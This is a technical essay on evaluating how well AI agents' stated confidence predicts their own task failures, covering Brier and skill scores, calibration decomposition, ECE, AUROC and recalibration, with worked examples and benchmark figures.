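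Skill scores compare a predictor with the system's own base rate, which can make a respectable Brier score look much weaker. GPT-5.2's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.224 on the 26 clean airline tasks in Princeton HAL's tests. The agent succeeded 68 percent of the time, so a constant failure probability of 0.32 would have scored 0.218. The skill is therefore about −0.03, although 26 tasks are too few to show that it is below zero. Forecasts of world events show a similar pattern. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from Polymarket, a betting site. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The base rate scored 0.216, so their skill was only 0.11 to 0.15.

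Finley's forecasts can be scored in the same way by treating them as probabilities of 1 and 0. Their Brier score is 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for never forecasting a tornado. If he had said "28 percent" when he predicted a tornado and "0.9 percent" when he did not, he would have scored 0.0153, compared with 0.0179 for the base rate, a skill of 0.14. He could not have known those percentages in advance, but the improvement shows that his score was poor mostly because he had to answer yes or no.

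A weak baseline inflates a skill score. Suppose the firm took its base rate from an older version of the agent that failed 35 percent of the time. The baseline's Brier score would rise from 0.160 to 0.183, and A's skill would rise from 0.29 to 0.38 with no change in A's forecasts. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in forecasts of when the Indian monsoon would begin. The AI models appeared more skilful when the test included the years 1965 to 1978, because the baseline, a historical average, did worse over the longer period. A record that mixes easy and hard kinds of task needs a stricter baseline than a single base rate for all tasks.

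Even with a good baseline, skill scores are not always comparable across systems. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix the quality of the forecasts with how predictable the situations are. For example, the best possible skill is 0 for a system that is equally likely to fail on every task, and 1 for a system that always fails on the same tasks. A low skill score may therefore reflect an unpredictable system rather than a bad predictor.

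### Winkler's score

Skill scores are also improper in general, although Gneiting and Raftery note that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting one's forecast becomes negligible in a large record. The gain can be large when the record is small. Suppose a firm calculated a skill score for each task, with a baseline of 0.2, and averaged the results. The baseline's squared error is 0.64 on a failure but only 0.04 on a success, so dividing by it makes a squared error on a success count 16 times as much as the same error on a failure. A forecaster who believed the risk was 0.3 would get the best expected score by reporting 0.026.

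In *Evaluating Probabilities*, published in 1994, Winkler proposed a score that avoids this problem and is easier to compare across situations. With a base rate of c, the score for one task is

[(c − y)² − (p − y)²] / D

where D is (1 − c)² if the forecast is above the base rate and c² if it is below. The top line is the improvement on the baseline, and D is the largest improvement possible on that side. The baseline itself gets 0, and a forecast that is certain and right gets 1. The score is proper because D depends only on the base rate and the side of it on which the forecast falls. A forecaster who believes that the risk is above the base rate would expect a negative score from a forecast below it.

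Predictor A's Winkler score is 0.35, and 85 percent of it comes from the 600 safest tasks. Those tasks account for only 12 of the 47 points by which A's total squared error is lower than the baseline's. They count for more in the Winkler score because its divisor, D, is 0.04 for predictions below the base rate and 0.64 for predictions above it.

Winkler tested his score on rain forecasts for 20 American cities. Lai and colleagues report that how often it rained in a city had a correlation of 0.87 with the Brier score, 0.76 with the skill score and 0.44 with Winkler's score. The lower correlation favors Winkler's score if forecasters are about equally good in wet and dry cities, but whether they are is unknown.

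Lai and colleagues' formula uses a different D, which also changes with the size of the forecast, and this makes the score improper. With a base rate of 0.2 and a true risk of 0.6, an honest forecast of 0.6 scores 0.33 on average under their formula, while a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.47. Anyone using software to calculate Winkler's score should check which version it uses.

Winkler's score is also very noisy when failures are rare. If a system fails 2 percent of the time, a forecast of 0.01 scores 0.75 when the system succeeds and about -49 when it fails. An ordinary skill score is simpler to explain and works well enough for a record of 1,000 tasks. Winkler's score is more useful for averaging results over many small groups of tasks with different base rates.

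### Telling whether one predictor beats another

Suppose a cheaper predictor makes the same forecasts as predictor A, except that it gives the 100 riskiest tasks a failure probability of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Its Brier score is 0.118 (95 percent interval 0.106 to 0.130), compared with 0.113 for A (0.101 to 0.125). The intervals overlap so much that the difference looks like chance.

But most of the uncertainty in each score comes from which tasks are in the record, and that affects both predictors alike. A paired comparison removes this shared uncertainty by subtracting A's squared error from the rival's on every task. The difference is zero on 900 tasks. On the other 100, it is 0.09 for the 80 failures and −0.11 for the 20 successes. The average over all the tasks is 0.005, with a 95 percent interval of 0.003 to 0.007, so A is clearly better on tasks like these. About 130 tasks would be enough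 for a paired interval to exclude zero. If the firm tested each predictor on a different set of tasks, it would need about 10,800 in each set. The gap between these sample sizes is unusually large because the predictors agree so often. Still, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) both use paired tests because comparing separate intervals can easily miss a real difference.

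In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.192. Their intervals overlapped, but the interval for the paired difference of 0.009 excluded zero, so the newer model was significantly worse. To compare models with the base rate, however, Li and colleagues only checked whether the base rate's score fell inside the model's own interval, without using pairing. Their finding that Qwen 32B was indistinguishable from the base rate (0.210 against 0.216) therefore comes from the weaker test.

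The usual way to get an interval for the average paired difference between two predictors is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks. Each draw has to use the same tasks for both predictors, and the interval is the middle 95 percent of the resampled averages. If the 1,000 rows were really 200 tasks with five runs each, and all five runs of a task always had the same outcome, the correct interval would be more than twice as wide, at about 0.001 to 0.009.

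Results on related tasks can also be correlated. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared models on research proposals in which groups of six comparisons shared the same background material. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11 to 27 percent wider. A firm whose tasks come from a few dozen repositories should resample whole repositories if it wants to know which predictor will do better on new repositories. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) correctly keeps related questions together, but that leaves only nine families to resample, and intervals based on so few groups tend to be too narrow.

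When the predictor is a language model, its forecasts may change between runs. The test in *AIA Forecaster* does not account for this variation. Turtel and colleagues collected five forecasts for each question and kept all five together when they resampled, so their result depends less on one lucky set of forecasts.

A firm that makes enough comparisons will eventually find a false winner. If it tests 20 equally good rivals against predictor A, it should expect about one of the 95 percent intervals to exclude zero by chance. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports dozens of paired differences and warns that its intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Checking the same comparison every week and stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero also makes a false winner more likely. To avoid this, the firm can set the number of tasks in advance or use the methods in *Comparing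 Sequential Forecasters* (2021), whose intervals remain valid however often the firm checks them.

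## Measuring calibration and discrimination separately

Predictor A's Brier score of 0.113 gives it a skill of 0.29, but the firm can't tell from either number what to fix. A's probabilities might be too high or too low, or A might not separate risky tasks from safe ones well enough. In 1973, Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that measure these two faults separately.

### Murphy's decomposition

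The decomposition groups tasks by forecast. If every task in a group gets the forecast f, and the group's observed failure rate is o, the group's average squared error is

(f − o)² + o(1 − o)

This is the same algebra used to show that the Brier score is proper. For the 100 tasks to which A gave a failure probability of 0.6, the score is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 per task, or 20 in total, as in the earlier table.

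Murphy's own derivation was long. A shorter one, by Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, compares three sets of forecasts for the same tasks. A's original forecasts have a Brier score of 0.113. Replacing each forecast with its group's observed failure rate (0.05, 0.3 or 0.8) gives 0.1075. Forecasting the base rate every time gives 0.160. Adding and subtracting the same numbers then gives

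0.113 = (0.113 − 0.1075) − (0.160 − 0.1075) + 0.160 = 0.0055 − 0.0525 + 0.160

or, in general,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Each group's error includes the term o(1 − o), which is the same for all three sets of forecasts, so it cancels in both brackets. Only squared distances remain, and the table shows how much each group contributes to them.

| A's forecast | Share of tasks | Observed failure rate | Calibration error: share × (forecast − observed)² | Resolution: share × (observed − 0.2)² |
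|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.0135 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.0040 | 0.0360 |
| All | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0055 | 0.0525 |

Calibration error measures how far the forecasts are from the observed failure rates, so lower is better. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", although a high value means unreliable forecasts. Resolution measures how far the groups' failure rates are from the base rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.2 × 0.8. It depends on how often the system fails and is the same for every predictor. Zhu and Ebert, two meteorologists, stress that it does not depend on forecast quality.

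Most of A's remaining error comes from limited resolution. A perfect predictor would have a resolution of 0.160, equal to the uncertainty, and A has about a third of that. Perfect calibration would raise A's skill only from 0.29 to 0.33. The remaining error of 0.1075 would come partly from luck in the agent's runs and partly from giving the same forecast to tasks with different risks. Running tasks twice would help separate these two sources.

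Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used the decomposition to compare weather models. A British physics-based model had better resolution than a European AI model in forecasts for the next few days, but by day five the AI model had better resolution at some temperatures.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed failure rate (vertical axis) against the forecast. Predictor A has three points, at (0.1, 0.05), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.8). Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. Calibration error is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal. Resolution is the average squared vertical distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate. Both averages weight each point by its number of tasks.

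A point below the diagonal means the forecast was too high, and a point above it means the forecast was too low. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* gives an example in which events forecast at 65 percent happen about 55 percent of the time. The guide suggests using such a diagram to make rough corrections to later forecasts.

The slope of the points shows whether the forecasts are too extreme or too cautious. According to *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, many diagrams have a slope shallower than the diagonal and cross it near the base rate. Such forecasts are overconfident, because the high ones are too high and the low ones too low. A's slope is steeper than the diagonal, so A is underconfident. The AI system failed less often than forecast on the tasks A rated safe, and more often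 than forecast on the tasks A rated risky.

AI researchers often use "overconfident" in a narrower sense, for a system that is too sure its answers are right. They usually plot accuracy against confidence in success. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that overconfidence puts points below the diagonal on this plot. If the plot instead shows observed failure rate against predicted failure probability, overconfidence puts points above the diagonal. For example, a system that is 95 percent sure of its answers but gets 80 percent of them right has a predicted failure probability of 0.05 and an observed failure rate of 0.20.

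The diagram should also show how many forecasts each point represents. In an example from ECMWF's guide, when forecasts made six days ahead gave a 90 percent chance of more than 1 mm of rain, that much fell only 60 percent of the time. When they gave a 90 percent chance of more than 20 mm, that much fell 80 percent of the time. According to the guide, the first figure deserves some trust but the second very little, because the model rarely gave heavy rain such a high probability.

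Consistency bars show how far a point could stray from the diagonal by chance. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced a way to draw them by assuming that the forecasts are correct, simulating the outcomes many times and marking the range of resulting frequencies. If A's forecast of 0.6 were correct, about 50 to 70 of the 100 tasks would fail in 95 percent of simulations. The agent failed on 80, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The forecast of 0.1 is also clearly wrong, because the agent failed on 30 tasks and the range is about 46 to 75.

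A smaller record would not have shown this. With 100 tasks in the same proportions, the agent would have failed on 8 of 10 tasks in the riskiest group and 3 of 60 in the safest, which are within the simulated ranges of 3 to 9 and 2 to 11. These simple simulations treat the tasks as independent, so the ranges are too narrow if the record includes several runs of the same task.

### Expected calibration error

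AI researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and take the gap between the average forecast and the observed failure rate in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin. If each of A's three forecasts has its own bin,

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.05

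ECE is easy to explain, since A's forecasts are off by 5 percentage points on average. But it has three serious faults.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all of A's forecasts went into one bin, the average forecast would be 0.21, the observed rate would be 0.20, and the ECE would be only 0.01, because the forecasts that are too high would almost cancel those that are too low. In practice, changing the bins usually has a smaller effect. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on a question-answering benchmark differed by up to about 13 percent between 10 and 20 bins. Most answers had one of a few confidence values, such as 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin's boundary could move many of them.

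Large differences in ECE between predictors can remain when the bins change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) calculated the ECE of one model's confidence scores under five binning rules. The ECE ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 for the original scores, from 0.096 to 0.116 after one kind of recalibration, and from 0.065 to 0.091 after another. The order of the three versions was the same under every rule, but another predictor with an ECE of 0.08 could have looked better or worse than the best version, depending on the rule.

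ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor has gaps between its forecasts and the observed failure rates, because those rates vary by chance, and ECE averages the sizes of the gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose the true failure probabilities in A's three groups were 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8, and a predictor forecast those probabilities exactly. Its average ECE would be about 0.014 on records of 1,000 tasks and about 0.06 on records of 50. On 50 tasks, this predictor would typically have a higher ECE than A has on 1,000.

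Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 examples and 15 bins, and found a large upward bias in the estimated calibration error. The bias can also be downward, since errors within a wide bin can cancel out. Bias in either direction affects which recalibration method looks best. For each of ten image classifiers, the researchers used a more careful estimate to identify the best of three methods. Choosing by standard ECE gave the same method for only three of the ten, while choosing by their own version of ECE gave it for seven. Their version puts equal numbers of examples in each bin and adds bins as long as the observed frequencies keep rising from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this version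 for language models.

The third fault is that ECE is not a proper score. Forecasting the base rate of 0.2 for all 1,000 tasks gives an ECE of 0, better than A's 0.05, although it doesn't help identify which tasks will fail. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same trick for a classifier, replacing every confidence with the model's average accuracy, and calls it "absurd". Reporting the true probabilities can even give a worse ECE on average. If they were 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8, a forecaster who reported them would expect an ECE of 0.014, but reporting 0.2 every time would give about 0.008, because the failure rate of all 1,000 tasks varies less than the rates of smaller groups. ECE should therefore never be the only score for a predictor, or the target in training one.

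### Fitting a rising curve instead of using bins

Changing the bins can't fully solve the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can reliably estimate squared calibration error from a finite sample without some assumption. For most predictors, it is reasonable to assume that the true failure rate never falls as the forecast rises.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, build their diagram on this assumption using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. The procedure sorts the tasks by forecast and calculates the failure rate for each forecast value. Wherever the failure rate falls from one forecast value to the next, it merges the two groups and uses their combined rate, repeating until no rate falls.

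For example, suppose a predictor makes forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for ten tasks each, and the system fails on 1, 3, 2 and 6 of them, respectively. The observed failure rates are 10, 30, 20 and 60 percent. The middle two rates are out of order, so their groups merge into one group of 20 tasks with a rate of 25 percent. The data determine the bins, so anyone who repeats the analysis will get the same ones.

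The choice of bins can matter a great deal when there are few forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan drew diagrams for rain forecasts on 92 days in Niamey, Niger, and the diagrams looked drastically different with 9, 10 or 11 equal-width bins. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts can also be unstable, often because many forecasts have the same value and fall on a boundary.

The fitted curve also gives a measure of calibration error: the Brier score of the original forecasts minus the Brier score after replacing them with the fitted rates. A's failure rates already rise from 5 to 30 to 80 percent, so the fit merges none of them and the result is Murphy's 0.0055. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends this measure in place of ECE.

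In simulations, the rising curve was more accurate than bins in almost every case, but using very few bins was slightly more accurate when the true curve was nearly flat, as it may well be for models whose stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The rising curve also hides real reversals. If a model fails more often at 100 percent stated confidence than at 90 percent, the procedure merges the two groups, so it is worth looking at the raw rates as well.

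### The ROC curve and AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination and ignores calibration. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each threshold. A firm using the forecasts as alarms picks a threshold and flags every task with a predicted failure probability at or above it. The hit rate is the share of failures it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of successes it flags. Predictor A allows three thresholds.

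| Tasks flagged | Failures flagged | Hit rate | Successes flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 200 | 0 | 0 of 800 | 0 |
| 0.6 only | 80 of 200 | 0.40 | 20 of 800 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 170 of 200 | 0.85 | 230 of 800 | 0.2875 |
| All | 200 of 200 | 1 | 800 of 800 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate and joins the points with straight lines. The curve follows the diagonal for a predictor with no discrimination, and runs up the left edge and along the top for a perfect one. The false alarm rate is easy to misread as the share of alarms that are false. When the firm flags only the tasks scored 0.6, the rate is 2.5 percent, but 20 of the 100 alarms are false.

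AUROC is the area under this curve, and counting pairs gives the same number. A's record has 200 failures and 800 successes, which make 160,000 pairs of one failure and one success. The 80 failures at 0.6 outrank the 780 successes at lower forecasts, which is 62,400 pairs in the right order. The 90 failures at 0.3 outrank the 570 successes at 0.1, which adds 51,300. In another 37,600 pairs, both tasks have the same forecast, and each tie counts as half. So

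AUROC = (62,400 + 51,300 + 18,800) / 160,000 = 0.83

For comparison, ECMWF's guide reports an area of 0.859 for forecasts of unusually cold temperatures in Europe 5 to 11 days ahead, and 0.593 for similar forecasts 19 to 32 days ahead.

Ties make up almost a quarter of A's pairs. When a model's confidence ratings hardly vary, nearly all pairs are ties, which is why Gemma 3 4B's AUROC was close to 0.5.

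AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so any remapping that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. If A halved its forecasts to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3, its AUROC would still be 0.83, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.113 to 0.139. Rounding can change AUROC because it can create new ties. If A gave 0.2 to every task that now has 0.1 or 0.3, its AUROC would fall to 0.69.

### How resolution and AUROC differ

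Resolution also stays the same when A halves its forecasts, because the groups and their failure rates don't change. When every task gets the same forecast, resolution is 0 and AUROC is 0.5, the lowest useful value for each. In one forecasting contest, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues found that AUROC was strongly associated with the discrimination term of the Brier score, their version of resolution, but only weakly with the Brier score itself.

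Resolution depends on the base rate, while AUROC does not. Suppose A's record had twice as many successes, spread over the three forecasts in the same proportions. The hit rates and false alarm rates would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.83. Resolution would fall from 0.0525 to 0.0265, because outcomes vary less when failures are rarer.

The two measures can also rank predictors differently. Suppose two new predictors each sort the 1,000 tasks into two groups.

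| | Riskier group | Safer group | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor B | 60 tasks, 60 failures | 940 tasks, 140 failures | 0.041 | 0.65 |
| Predictor C | 500 tasks, 175 failures | 500 tasks, 25 failures | 0.023 | 0.73 |

B identifies 60 certain failures but can't rank the other 940 tasks. C makes no certain predictions, but it puts most failures in the riskier half. Resolution squares each group's distance from the base rate, so B's small, extreme group adds a lot to its resolution. AUROC weights every pair of a failure and a success equally, and B leaves most of these pairs tied.

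Resolution is easier to interpret than AUROC. It is how much the forecasts, once recalibrated, would improve on the Brier score of always predicting the base rate. AUROC, even for calibrated forecasts, amounts to an average over decision thresholds with weights that depend on the predictor's own forecasts, so the weights differ between predictors. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues cite the statistician David Hand, who called this dependence "absurd". AUROC is still convenient for comparison with published results, because most AI papers report it and few report resolution.

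### Recalibration

Logistic scaling recalibrates a predictor with two numbers, a and b, fitted to past outcomes:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Changing *a* moves all the forecasts up or down. A value of *b* above 1 makes them more extreme, which corrects underconfidence, and a value between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme. The best fit to A's record has *a* at about 0.60 and *b* at about 1.64, which turns forecasts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 into 0.047, 0.31 and 0.78. Calibration error on the same record falls from 0.0055 to about 0.0001. For two outcomes, temperature scaling is a simpler version that keeps *a* at 0 and fits only *b*.

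Isotonic regression can also correct the forecasts, by replacing each one with the height of the rising curve. For A, this gives exactly 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8. Isotonic regression can correct errors of almost any shape, whereas logistic scaling can only shift and stretch. But it needs more data, because it can fit chance variation as well as real patterns. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, which had about 1,000 items divided into several groups, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than isotonic regression under all five binning rules. Logistic scaling is probably the better starting point for a firm with a few hundred outcomes.

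These methods correct only calibration error. Logistic scaling with a positive b keeps the order of the forecasts, so it leaves resolution and AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can change both slightly when it merges groups that are out of order. Neither method can separate two tasks that got the same forecast. Separating them requires new information, such as better features for an assessor or more sampled answers from the system.

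The forecasts for Niamey show how much recalibration could help. The European Centre's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the base rate's 0.244. Their calibration error was 0.066 and their resolution 0.044, so recalibration could have lowered the score to 0.200, better than the base rate. A simple statistical forecast had a resolution of 0.056, so with perfect calibration it would have scored 0.188, better than the recalibrated European forecasts.

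Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment. That seems right for someone who has to use a system's stated confidence as it is. But a firm with its own record of outcomes can easily correct poor calibration, whereas it may need a new predictor to correct poor discrimination.

Estimates of what recalibration can achieve are usually too optimistic if they are computed on the same outcomes used to fit the recalibration. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns of this for Murphy's decomposition. In the extreme case, every task gets a slightly different forecast and forms its own group. Each group's observed failure rate is then 0 or 1, so the "recalibrated" forecasts look perfect.

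Siegert shows a milder case with 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the last. Recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.139 to 0.116 with five bins and to 0.128 with logistic scaling. The bins may have done better only because they fitted the noise in the 27 outcomes, and a forecaster would have to test both methods on other years to find out. Similarly, a firm has to test a recalibrated predictor on tasks it did not use for fitting, and again after each update to the system.

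## Where calibration and discrimination disagree

Two new predictors, which reuse the labels B and C, show how far calibration and discrimination can diverge on the record of 1,000 tasks. B predicts the base rate of 0.2 for every task. C sorts the tasks into the same three groups as A, but gives them failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 instead of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Predictor | Forecasts | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Skill |
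|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.113 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0 |
| C | 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.176 | −0.10 |

C's forecasts add up to 31 expected failures, but the agent failed 200 times. C's calibration error (0.069) is larger than its resolution (0.0525), so its skill is negative even though it ranks tasks as well as A does.

B is still useful for planning. If the firm expects 500 more tasks of the same kind, B implies about 100 failures, whereas C implies only 15 or 16. The firm can use B's estimate to budget staff time for the failures or to decide that the agent isn't worth using.

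C is better for choosing which tasks to check. If staff can check 100 of the 1,000 tasks, the 100 with C's highest forecasts include 80 failures, while 100 chosen at random would include about 20. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with good discrimination and poor calibration can still handle the half of its work it is most confident about. If the firm used C to pick the safest 500 tasks, about 25 would fail, compared with about 100 if it used B and had to pick at random. But a rule such as "check every task with a forecast above 0.30" would flag no tasks if the firm used C's forecasts.

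Recalibration on this record would raise C's skill to 0.33, the same as for A, but it can't help B.

### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination for agents built on 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence and suggested things to consider, such as whether it had run into errors. They chose this method because most users of closed models cannot access token probabilities or activations.

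One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The other was τ-bench, limited to the 26 airline tasks without known faults in the answer key.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially the Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. However, the gains on τ-bench began close to chance. The average AUROC across the 15 agents is about 0.56 on τ-bench, compared with 0.72 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and the two-benchmark averages in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

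The table shows seven of the agents on GAIA, in order of release. Princeton publishes one minus the ECE and one minus the Brier score, so the figures here are converted. Skill compares each agent with a constant forecast of its own success rate.

| Agent | Success rate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.51 | −3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.36 | −0.45 |
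| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.27 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.21 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, was very overconfident, yet its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini 3.5 Flash's did two years later. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, calibration improved (ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.21) while discrimination got worse (AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.57). With 165 questions, that drop in AUROC is probably too large to be due to chance, but the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 could easily be.

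Calibration did not improve everywhere. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident on GAIA. Its average confidence was about 49 percent, although it got 73 percent of the questions right.

### When blanket confidence starts to look calibrated

An agent's ECE can improve without any change in how it reports confidence. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its success rate. An agent that is always 95 percent sure has an ECE of 0.45 when it succeeds half the time and 0.15 when it succeeds 80 percent of the time.

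Something like this seems to have happened on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues found that all the agents were severely overconfident there, so adding the success rate to the ECE gives a fair estimate of average confidence. The figures in the table come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. (This GPT-5.2 is not the "xhigh" version discussed earlier.)

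| Agent | Released | Average confidence (estimate) | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 88% | 21% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 99% | 59% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 88% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 91% | 80% | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 100% | 81% | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Average confidence was between 88 and 100 percent throughout. ECE fell mainly because newer agents solved more of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored almost exactly as it would have if it had reported 100 percent confidence every time. An agent that does this has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its failure rate. Gemini's failure rate was 0.19, its ECE was 0.19, and its Brier score was 0.18. The same was true on GAIA, where its failure rate was 0.21, its ECE was 0.21, and its Brier score was 0.20.

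The result for GPT-5.5 is more encouraging, because its AUROC rose to 0.72. But GPT-5.5 failed only about a fifth of the time on 26 tasks, so the AUROC is based on roughly five tasks' worth of failures.

A rising success rate can't explain all the progress in calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.03 on GAIA with a success rate of 69 percent. If it had reported full confidence on every task, its ECE would have been 0.31. It also had one of the two highest AUROCs on that benchmark, so an agent can do well on both calibration and discrimination.

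### The Brier score as the only summary

Rabanser and colleagues report calibration and AUROC separately and say that both need tracking. But their overall predictability score is only one minus the Brier score. They argue that this score is proper and rewards an agent for both calibration and discrimination.

In one of their examples, an agent that reviews code is 70 percent sure of each submission, while a second agent is 95 percent sure of correct submissions and 30 percent sure of incorrect ones. Suppose that 70 percent of the submissions are correct. The first agent's ECE is then 0 and the second's is 0.125, so the first scores better even though its confidence doesn't distinguish correct submissions from incorrect ones. The Brier score ranks them correctly, at 0.21 for the first and 0.029 for the second.

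The predictability score can mislead when it is used to compare agents with different success rates. On the invented record, B would score 0.84, which equals the highest score of any agent on GAIA, even though B can't tell one task from another. Twelve of the 15 agents on GAIA score lower than they would have by always forecasting their own success rate. GPT-5.2 scores about the same as it would have, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 score higher.

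The constant forecasts benefit slightly from hindsight. If a firm estimated an agent's success rate from 50 earlier tasks of the same kind, the error in the estimate would worsen the constant forecast's Brier score by about 2 percent on average.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both score 0.80 for predictability on GAIA, but GPT-5.5 has a skill of 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.76, while Gemini has a skill of −0.21 and an AUROC of 0.57. GPT-5.5's confidence would be much more useful to a firm deciding which answers to check.

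For an agent that always reports certainty, one minus the Brier score equals accuracy. On τ-bench, this score rose from 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.82 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the success rate rose from 59 to 81 percent and the AUROC stayed near chance. This is a problem for the study because its main claim is that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, and its proposed metrics are meant to be independent of accuracy. The skill score would remove most of the problem and can be calculated from Princeton's published figures. Reporting AUROC beside it is still best, because an agent with negative skill may need only recalibration, like C, or may report confidence that doesn't separate its successes from its failures.

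### Training an agent to forecast its outcome

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* is more controlled because it compares one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. At every step, the agent chose an action and gave its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

In each round of training, the agent tried four tasks six times each. The outcome of each attempt was the label for every step in it. The reward combined success at the task with a calibration reward, which was one minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. The study tested four versions of the calibration reward, all with an added term, called spread or dispersion, to stop confidence from collapsing to a single value or to the ends of the scale. The "balanced" versions also gave successes and failures equal total weight.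 A control version rewarded the agent for stating its confidence in the right format but not for calibration.

Before training, average confidence was 0.475, but a fraction of only 0.057 of the steps belonged to successful attempts. About 20 percent of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts ran roughly four times as long, so they supplied most of the steps. Training with the four calibration rewards lowered average confidence to between 0.082 and 0.163.

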